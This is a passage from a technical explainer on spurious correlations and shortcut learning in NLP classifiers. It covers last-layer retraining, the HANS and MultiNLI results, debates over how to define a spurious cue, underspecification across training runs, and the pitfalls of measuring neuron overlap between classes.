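where e(x) is the list of activations that the earlier layers produce for text x, wₖ is a list of weights, and bₖ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The method has four steps:

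1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, on data that contain the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze all the others, so that their weights no longer change.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out texts. Keep every text in the smallest group (such as entailed pairs with a negation word) and draw the same number from each of the other groups.
4. Run these texts through the frozen layers and fit a new final layer to the activations, using logistic regression with a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero. The team did this for ten random draws and averaged the weights.

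Suppose a film-review classifier has just two activations. One is +1 for a favourable opinion and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the other is +1 if the review ends in an exclamation mark and −1 if it doesn't. Ordinary training might produce the score opinion + 3 × mark, where a score above zero means "positive". "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" then scores −1 + 3 = 2, which is wrong. In the balanced set the mark says nothing about the label, so the refit might produce 3 × opinion + 0 × mark. The same review now scores −3, which is right, although the activations haven't changed. (These numbers are invented.)

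The real networks were BERT models. On MultiNLI, the suspected cue was a negation word in the hypothesis, which usually signals a contradiction in the training data. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered average accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy there from 55.6% to 70.1%, with a larger drop in average accuracy, from 92.1% to 87.2%.

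The new layer can only reweight activations that the frozen layers already produce. If these activations encoded only whether the hypothesis contained a negation, the new layer would average 33% on balanced MultiNLI groups, because negation would not help predict which of the three labels was correct. The activations must therefore have contained much more information about the intended feature.

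*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) includes a control for whether the refit itself learned the task from the balanced examples. Refitting the last layer of a BERT that had never been fine-tuned on MultiNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.4%, barely above guessing. After ordinary fine-tuning on the skewed data, the same refit reached 73.8%. Fine-tuning had therefore made the intended feature much easier to read from the activations, even though the skewed data also encouraged a shortcut.

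They also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On MultiNLI, the best version of group DRO reached 73.5% worst-group accuracy, against 67.5% for ordinary training. After refitting, the figures were 73.3% and 72.6%, so most of the method's advantage came from better weights in the final layer.

The original classifier is still unreliable because it gave the cue too much weight, and Izmailov and colleagues warn practitioners not to conclude that spurious correlations are unimportant. Refitting, like measuring worst-group accuracy, works only for a cue that someone already suspects. Even after the refit, BERT's accuracy on its worst MultiNLI group remained about 7 points below its average. In an image experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, refitting could not recover the intended feature well when a very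 simple cue predicted the label perfectly in training and the intended feature was much harder to learn. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that refitting can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When one neuron carries both features

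In the film-review example, opinion and punctuation each had their own activation. Real networks may mix them. Suppose neuron A is opinion + punctuation and neuron B is opinion − punctuation. Both neurons respond to punctuation, and deleting either one also removes information about the opinion. But A + B is 2 × opinion, so a final layer that gives them equal weight recovers the opinion exactly.

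Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied how genuine and spurious features mix in networks pretrained on large image collections. The task was to distinguish water birds from land birds, with the background as the spurious cue. They scored each neuron by how strongly the bird and the background influenced it, then trained a linear classifier on only the most bird-focused neurons. In the older ResNet-50, keeping 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. In the newer DINOv2, removing neurons this way made the results worse.

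A linear transformation worked better. The team trained it with labels for both the bird and the background to split ResNet-50's activations into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after a further step that kept the directions with the most variation. The team estimated that the best achievable result was 82.9%. Although the features were mixed across neurons, the team could largely separate them using labels for both.

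The experiment therefore weakens the claim that a model which contains the intended feature will use it without also relying on the cue. Training on skewed data does little to push the final layer toward the combination that cancels the cue. In a related result for text, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and found that both the intended feature and the cue, negation, became easier to detect from the activations. Worst-group accuracy at detecting negation rose from 69.9% to 83.6%.

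### What pretraining changes

Izmailov and colleagues also compared models with different pretraining. The table gives their results on MultiNLI, including those for a BERT that started from random weights. DeBERTa is a later model with a modified design.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| BERT-base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
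| BERT-large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 33 points without pretraining to 16 for BERT-base and 9 for DeBERTa-large. The model without pretraining learned the task badly, even though it had learned to detect the negation cue. The presence of a negation word could be decoded from its activations with 94.9% worst-group accuracy, higher than for any of the pretrained models. The comparison with DeBERTa doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because the model's design also differs.

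An earlier study helps explain this effect of pretraining. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a test set on which the word-overlap rule fails. BERT-base scored 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5% with it, and RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%. Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on the ordinary test levelled off after about three passes through the data, but much of the gain on HANS came later, with accuracy rising until about the tenth pass.

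Tu and colleagues suspected that the models were learning from the few training pairs that break the word-overlap rule. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail it, whereas McCoy and colleagues had counted 261. They then removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

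Pretraining made the models better at learning from rare exceptions, but they still needed some in the training data. It helped very little on a harder test of the same kind, which pairs questions such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Models trained to recognise paraphrases tended to call these equivalent. BERT-base scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and RoBERTa-large scored 39.5%. The training data contained only 247 comparable exceptions, and the sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS.

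### Current models on the old tests

The word-overlap failure persists in small models and in models fine-tuned on little data. *UNMASK* reports that a BERT-base with standard fine-tuning scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not entail it. Larger models can fail too. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a Llama and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI score 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed half of HANS, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% on the whole HANS test for Google's small Gemma 3 1B, which was prompted with examples instead of fine-tuned.

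Large prompted models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS without any examples, while their fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%. Their results also give a reason for caution about HANS scores. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often, which helps on HANS because it is designed to catch models that accept entailment too readily.

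Some of the errors that models still make on ordinary tests are not clearly errors. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had labelled incorrectly and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer. The larger models tested generally did better than the smaller ones, but none exceeded 70% on the hardest part of ANLI, where people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

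Syllogisms whose validity conflicts with their believability, such as a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, show more clearly whether newer models judge by logic or by plausibility. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six of 14 models judged validity with over 95% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%, and its answers matched the believability of the conclusion about half the time, as expected if it ignored believability. The answers of two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, matched believability more often than validity.

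Contrast sets test models on examples that have been edited slightly to change the correct answer. The original ones, from 2020, lowered accuracy by 10% to 25%, according to *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026). In a similar test, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups each logical question with rewritten versions, such as its contrapositive or a double negation. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent across the versions in only 86.6% of the groups, and GPT-5.4-mini in 60.3%. When GPT-5.4-mini was allowed to reason before answering, its consistency rose to 85.4%. Shortcuts don't account for the whole gap between accuracy and consistency, because a single wrong answer can make a whole group inconsistent. But the two models differed by 26 points in consistency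 despite having the same accuracy.

The largest recent drops in score come from *Caliper* (2026), in which nine leading models lose an average of 29.6 points on one test of causal reasoning and 18.0 on another when the researchers replace familiar nouns. This shows that the models depend on those words, but some of that dependence may be legitimate, because people also use their knowledge of things like fire and glass to work out what causes what.

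### Whether the models had seen the tests

MultiNLI and HANS have been public for years, so a model may have seen the test items in pretraining. This contamination could raise scores without any improvement in what the model has learned. It might also explain an odd result from Elazar and colleagues. As they put more MultiNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose, but the share of answers it changed after a premise swap fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised labels, which would help with the original pairs but not with the swapped ones.

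Madaan and colleagues trained two models themselves, so they could search the training data for eight-token sequences from the tests. They found virtually no score inflation from this overlap, and almost no overlap at all for HANS. Much of the overlap for other tests probably came from premises, which the datasets' makers had taken from public texts. These results don't settle whether overlap inflated GPT-4o's scores, since its training data are not public.

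Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, approached the question by deleting words. They removed all nouns from the test sentences and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model retained:

retained share = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

GPT-4o retained 56% on MultiNLI and 26% on ANLI. Every other model that answered directly showed the same pattern, and only Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, retained similar shares on both. If memorisation were responsible, models should perform better on items whose text was in their training data. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and those seven went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

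Their best evidence comes from 368 new items, most of them based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Two language models not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some with instructions to avoid that dataset's best-known cues. Human volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across the eight models, or seven in the last row.

| | MultiNLI style | Without known cues |
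|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Retained without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Retained with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The lower rows show that models can exploit the old cues. On the MultiNLI-style items, they retained more of their score when nouns were removed, and less when small words such as "not" and "never" were removed. But like a hypothesis-only score, this shows what a model does when part of the input is missing. On complete sentences, each model scored only 1 to 5 points higher with the cues than without them. Neither memorised test items nor the best-known cues can explain scores of 93% to 98% on new items without those cues.

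Other cues might explain the high scores. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scores 72% on SNLI and 88% on items that GPT-4 wrote, so language models can reproduce and even exaggerate the habits of crowd workers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ruled out the best-known cues, but they note that hypotheses in the two styles also differ in length and that a single volunteer checked most of their items. The items were also easy, and the team did not design them to defeat the word-overlap rule, so GPT-4o's 82% on HANS still lacks a comparable check on new sentences.

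## The case that the line between genuine and spurious depends on the intended use

Some researchers doubt that the data can show whether a cue is genuine or spurious, though people arguing over high scores usually assume that every cue is one or the other. In the film-review example, 95% of the reviews that ended in an exclamation mark were positive. The word "superb" could have exactly the same distribution, and no calculation on the labelled texts would show that the word expresses an opinion while the mark is only a habit of punctuation.

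Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few of the first 65 papers they analysed relied on a causal definition like this. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or could cause harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, the name of a widely disliked director may generalise as a predictor of bad reviews on every site but be irrelevant to what a particular reviewer thinks.

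### A statistical test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter definition, under which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader works out the opinion from how the words combine. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label, so with two labels, P(positive | word) = 0.5 for every word.

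Real datasets depart from this, and Gardner and colleagues explain why with a simple model of annotator bias. Imagine someone drawing texts from a collection in which a word is equally common in positive and negative texts. Whenever a negative text contains the word, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. The positive texts with the word all survive, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones do, so

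P(positive | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 if r = 0 and rises to 1 if the person rejects every such text. The model is meant only to approximate how biased writing and selection affect a dataset, not to describe psychology.

To detect the bias, the team calculates a z-statistic for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of texts with the label, p₀ is the expected share, and n is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose a word occurs in 400 texts and 60% of them are positive, when the expected share is 50%. The denominator is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, so z = 0.10 / 0.025 = 4. In the rejection model this corresponds to r = 1/3, meaning that the word started in 240 positive and 240 negative texts and the annotators discarded 80 of the negative ones.

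A word with no real association would reach a z of 4 only about once in 30,000 cases. But SNLI, the inference dataset that Gardner and colleagues tested, contains 28,000 different words, so about one of them would reach 4 by chance. Their correction for testing so many words raises the threshold to roughly 5. A word with a 60% share would need to occur in a little over 600 texts to pass it. Collecting more texts in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. If the word occurred in 40,000 texts with the same 60% share, its z would be 40.

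Earlier searches for cue words ranked them by the strength of the association, which favours striking words such as "nobody". The z-statistic also accounts for frequency, and it gave high values to many inconspicuous words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest values for neutral pairs, and "there" had the highest for entailed ones.

To test whether such words affect a trained model, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 that had the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for the label by 8 to 15 percentage points. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in context. Predicting from past frequencies is also arguably correct when the input provides no other information.

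### Should "excellent" predict a positive review?

One objection to calling all these correlations spurious is that some are good evidence of the class. A reader who sees only the word "excellent" has good reason to guess that the review is positive, and a classifier that gave the word no weight would be less accurate. The z-statistic for "excellent" would be high, but it measures only how far the share of positive reviews among those containing the word is from 50%, not why it differs.

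Gardner and colleagues accept much of this, so even their definition depends on what the classifier is for. They say that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but is misleading if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing every such correlation is neither feasible nor desirable. They give a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model could still memorise the four word pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would prevent this, but each text would then appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. They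 add that readers need default assumptions because people leave much unsaid. For example, readers need to assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, even though this is sometimes wrong.

### Informative words and irrelevant changes

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a word carries information about the label from whether changing the word would change the label. It uses an artificial grammar with sentences such as "The pizza was delicious," which name a food and then give an opinion of it.

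Suppose that half of the sentences are positive and that the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 20% of those about sushi are. Suppose also that one sentence in five has a negated verb, whatever the opinion, so some of the praise reads "wasn't disappointing". (The percentages are invented, but the grammar allows them.)

| Word | Share of sentences with it that are positive | Replacement | Effect on the opinion |
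|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | "sushi" | none |
| "delicious" | 80% | "disappointing" | reverses it |
| "was" | 50% | "wasn't" | reverses it |

If "pizza" and "delicious" occur equally often, they have the same z-statistic, though only "delicious" expresses the opinion. "Was" has a z-statistic of zero, though negating it reverses the opinion in any of the sentences. Eisenstein concludes that a word is a spurious cue only if it correlates with the label and the label stays the same when the word changes. Establishing the second condition requires knowledge of the task. The distinction matters in practice because the popularity of pizza can easily vary from one site to another, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable.

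Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on the model. Let Z be a property that should not matter, such as the dish, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

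The person analysing the model must choose Z. Veitch and colleagues say, for example, that using a film's genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in one application but not another.

Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about sushi, so the team looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. Those signs depend on how the text and label are causally related. When a reviewer chooses a star rating and then explains it, the label affects the text, and an invariant classifier's output should be independent of Z among texts with the same label. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text affects the label. If a common cause, such as the type of product, then links Z to the label, the output should be independent of Z across all texts. The two conditions generally conflict, so the same table of word counts can need different corrections depending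 on how the labels were produced.

The team tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions, then swapping positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. In one task, BERT had to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing, which sentiment shouldn't affect. The first condition applies because the product shapes the text. Enforcing that condition made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while enforcing the second made them more sensitive.

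Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions on every site.

### The director's name and the word "not"

Invariance is a sensible requirement for a director's name in a film review. It makes no sense for the word "not", which often changes the correct label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

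- The probability of necessity covers texts that contain the cue and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency covers texts that lack the cue and have a different label. It is the probability that adding the cue would produce the label.

Necessity and sufficiency are both low for "Spielberg" and a positive review, since replacing or adding the name rarely affects the opinion. For negation and contradiction, necessity is high and sufficiency is low. He He gives the example of "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs". Removing "don't" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary. But "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" are compatible, so the word isn't sufficient. A good classifier should therefore ignore the director's name but use the negation together with the rest of the sentence.

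Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that, under a strict reading, this definition makes almost every feature of language spurious, because context can nearly always override it. In practice, the probability of necessity is more useful for deciding how to test a model. A tester can replace an irrelevant cue and check that the prediction stays the same, but has to keep a necessary cue and change the context to see whether the model relies on the cue alone.

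That second kind of test is harder to interpret, because changing the context also brings in new material. Joshi and colleagues count word overlap as a necessary cue for entailment, since replacing a shared word with a random one usually breaks the entailment. The non-entailed HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. RoBERTa-large labelled only 56.2% of them correctly, compared with 93.6% of non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with high overlap. Part of its poor HANS score may come from unfamiliar grammar. Unfamiliar grammar is a weaker explanation for BERT-base's score of 12.9% on the same HANS pairs, which is far below chance. The high scores on the MultiNLI pairs may also partly reflect the negation shortcut.

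Treating a necessary cue as irrelevant can damage a classifier. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the cue and the label were independent, then removed information about the cue from the model's activations. Accuracy hardly changed when the cue was a pair of exclamation marks the researchers had planted, but when the cue was word overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on non-entailed sentence pairs with high overlap.

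A word can also have both a legitimate and a spurious association with the same label. "Not" often creates a contradiction, but SNLI's crowd workers also used it unusually often when writing contradictions. Its correlation with the contradiction label combines both effects, so calling the word itself genuine or spurious would be misleading.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

All these proposals rely on people to judge which changes matter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, question whether human judgement has any special standing from the classifier's point of view. They worked with images because changes to pixels can be too small to see, which has no close equivalent in text. Their main experiment had four steps:

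1. Take CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and assign each photograph a new class by a fixed rule. For example, every dog might become a cat.
2. Alter the pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigns the photograph to its new class.
3. Train a second classifier on the altered photographs with the new labels, which look wrong to a person.
4. Test the second classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

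The classifier labelled 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible features had pointed to the wrong class throughout training, so the classifier must have learned patterns that people can't see but that also occur in ordinary photographs. When the researchers chose the new labels at random instead, its accuracy was 63.3%.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these patterns are real features of the data, and that to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. They call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change an adversary is allowed to make, and people decide what those allowed changes are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that the patterns are more than noise in one training set.

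The experiment rules out noise, but the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so it can't show whether the patterns would still predict the class in photographs from another source, which is where shortcuts fail. The closest parallel in text may be words such as "for" and "to" in SNLI. They would also help a classifier on held-out pairs, but if their association with neutral pairs comes from the crowd workers' habits, it may not hold in other people's writing.

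### Equal scores, different models

If the data don't determine which cue is right, training that rewards only accuracy may produce a model that relies on any of them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in other settings.

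McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the random choices made in training. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of these models as using syntax and others as treating a sentence almost like an unordered bag of words.

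D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining by pretraining five BERT models separately and fine-tuning each one 20 times. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so ordinary accuracy was almost no help in picking the best model on HANS. They found similar variation in a task where the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

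These results complicate the argument that training pushes models towards shortcuts. If a shortcut were needed for the best score, every run should learn it to a similar degree. The variation between runs suggests that developers could often require a model to learn a better rule without losing accuracy, if they can specify that rule. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the application. For example, one model they discuss predicts kidney injury from hospital records and relies partly on when staff order blood tests. This may cause no trouble while a hospital keeps its routine, but the model could miss cases if the routine changes.

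### What a tester has to write down

Even if the line between genuine and spurious depends on use, a developer can't excuse every failure by declaring the cue acceptable, because whether a model relies on a cue is a fact about the model. For instance, the tests in *UNMASK* confirmed more cues in one model than in another on the same dataset, and that difference doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

The meaning of the label is also often enough to determine whether a feature is genuine or spurious. "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge" in any application, so a model that predicts entailment is wrong. If the label is the reviewer's opinion, deleting an exclamation mark from the review will almost never change the label.

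The intended use matters more for choosing the label and deciding which failures are tolerable. A shop that wants to estimate its own customers' star ratings can reasonably use exclamation marks as evidence, as long as their habits stay the same. A company that compares opinions across several sites can't rely on exclamation marks in the same way, because habits may differ between sites. A researcher who wants to show that a model understands language needs evidence that it can also interpret "excellent" correctly in a sarcastic review.

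The third position is therefore most useful as a requirement that testers write down, before they test a model, which changes to a text should leave the label unchanged. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls tests of such changes invariance tests and contrasts them with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Testers need both, since a classifier that gives every text the same label passes all the invariance tests. For film reviews, the invariance tests might change the director's name or remove exclamation marks, and the sensitivity tests might add "not" before "good". Once people agree on the tests, experiments can settle disagreements about how often accurate models fail them.

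Even for simple edits, someone has to check the labels of the edited texts. Replacing the title "Titanic" is usually harmless, but it can change the opinion in a review that calls a film as good as Titanic. The lists also include only changes that someone has thought of. Across the 100 models that D'Amour and colleagues tested, accuracy on HANS had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with accuracy on any other inference stress test, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the rest. Retraining with a different random seed can also change which cues a model relies on, so D'Amour and colleagues advise treating each result as evidence about one trained model, not about the method that produced it.

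## What overlap between class-specific features shows

Invariance and sensitivity tests cover only the cues that someone has thought of. Overlap between class-specific features might give developers a warning sign that doesn't depend on suspecting the right cue. To measure it, an analyst uses an attribution method to rank the tokens or neurons that matter most for each class, keeps the top of each ranking as that class's feature set, and counts the members that the sets share. Nearly identical sets may suggest that the model has no genuine features for each class and that its high accuracy rests on a shortcut, but they don't prove it.

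That conclusion doesn't follow, because a shortcut also has to distinguish the classes. A classifier that relies on exclamation marks needs some internal activity that differs between reviews with and without them, or it would give every review the same label. If shared features meant that a model couldn't distinguish the classes, it would be inaccurate rather than accurate because of a shortcut.

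### Accurate models can reuse features across classes

Suppose a film-review classifier has one neuron that is strongly positive for favourable opinions and strongly negative for unfavourable ones, and it predicts "positive" whenever the neuron is above zero. Ranking neurons by absolute value puts this one first for both classes, so the overlap is 100% even though the model uses the intended feature. One feature is enough to separate two classes, and a linear final layer can separate three classes with two features.

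Many researchers think that larger networks also reuse neurons because they represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. The invented example below fits three news topics into two neurons.

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
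|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Business | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Science | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To classify a text, the final layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in each row and adds the results. A business text with activations of −0.5 and 0.87 scores about 1 for business and −0.5 for each of the other topics, so the model labels it correctly, as it does texts on sport and science. Business and science have identical feature sets, because both use both neurons, but the model never confuses them.

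Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but they can also become polysemantic without it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which random starting weights produced polysemantic neurons even though the network had spare capacity. Neither cause depends on whether the represented features are intended or spurious.

### Three ways to rank neurons

Haider and colleagues measured overlap in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on five classification datasets. For each class, they took the top-ranked 30% of neurons. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the sets for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%. They call a neuron polysemantic if it ranks highly for more than one class. This definition is looser than the usual one, since it would include the opinion neuron described above, which responds to only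 one concept.

They compared three ways of ranking neurons:

- **Max activation** takes the absolute value of a neuron's activation on each text of a class and averages the results. Haider and colleagues used this ranking for the 60% figure.
- **Probe analysis** trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights for each class.
- **Probeless** compares a neuron's average activation between classes, without training a classifier.

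The probeless method comes from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. It scores a neuron by adding up the differences over all pairs of classes:

r = Σ |q(c) − q(c′)|

Here q(c) is the neuron's average activation on texts of class c. The formula gives one ranking for the whole task. If an analyst uses that ranking for both classes of a two-class task, the overlap is 100% whatever the model has learned.

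Probe analysis has almost the same effect when there are two classes. The probe's prediction depends only on the difference between each neuron's two weights. Haider and colleagues also penalise large weights during training, and the penalty for a given difference is smallest when the two weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, such as +0.4 for positive and −0.4 for negative. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their weights ignores the sign, so the two classes again have the same list of neurons.

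Max activation doesn't force the lists to match, but it doesn't depend on the model's predictions. A neuron whose activation is close to 5 on every text ranks highly for both classes, even if the final layer gives it no weight. A neuron that averages +3 on positive reviews and −3 on negative ones also ranks equally highly for both, although it separates the classes very well. An overlap of 60% could consist mostly of either kind of neuron.

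### How much overlap to expect by chance

Some overlap arises even between random sets. A layer of the standard small GPT-2 has 768 neurons, so the top 30% is about 230. If an analyst picked two sets of 230 at random, each neuron in the first set would have a 230/768 chance of being in the second:

expected number shared = 230 × 230 / 768 ≈ 69

That is 30% of each set. In general, two random sets that each contain a given share of all neurons overlap by that share, so two sets of the top 50% of neurons would overlap by half.

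An overlap of 60% means about 138 shared neurons, twice the average for random selection. Random selection would rarely miss that average by more than a dozen neurons, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the overlap is much less dramatic than 60% sounds, because chance alone would produce about 30%.

Antverg and Belinkov report this baseline in their study of which neurons in a multilingual version of BERT respond to grammatical number (singular or plural). With the probeless ranking, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. They took this as a sign that the model uses some of the same neurons for the same concept in different languages. A different ranking method rarely showed such consistency between languages, so the conclusion depended on the choice of ranking.

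Random sets are also the wrong baseline for a ranking that favours neurons with large activations regardless of class. On DBPedia-14, a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, Haider and colleagues found at least seven GPT-2 neurons that were in the top 5% for every category. If the 14 sets were random, we would expect practically none. The most likely explanation is that these neurons are very active on almost any text.

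Shuffling the labels gives a better comparison. The analyst assigns the reviews to two groups at random and ranks the neurons for each group. Neurons that are always active will top both lists, so the two sets may be nearly identical. If shuffled IMDB labels gave an overlap of 95%, the real figure of 60% would be evidence that the classes activate different neurons, not that they activate the same ones. (The 95% is invented.)

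### Ranking by size or by sign

The way signs are treated can change the overlap from complete to zero without changing the model. Suppose a classifier reads "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" and computes two scores, called logits, one for positive and one for negative. Only the difference between them affects the prediction. The table gives invented contributions from four words. The second column reverses the signs of the first because a word that raises positive relative to negative lowers negative relative to positive by the same amount.

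| Word | Contribution to positive minus negative | Contribution to negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| "dull" | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| "acting" | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| "plot" | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The contributions in the first column add up to +0.7, so the classifier predicts "positive". If the analyst ranks the words by the absolute value of their contributions, the top two for both classes are "superb" and "dull", and the overlap is 100%. If the analyst ranks them by signed value, the top two are "superb" and "acting" for positive and "dull" and "plot" for negative, and the overlap is 0%.

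The signed ranking is closer to the usual meaning of a class-specific feature, since "dull" is evidence against a positive review. But with two classes, it always gives zero overlap if each set contains only features that support its class, so that result is as uninformative as the 100% overlap.

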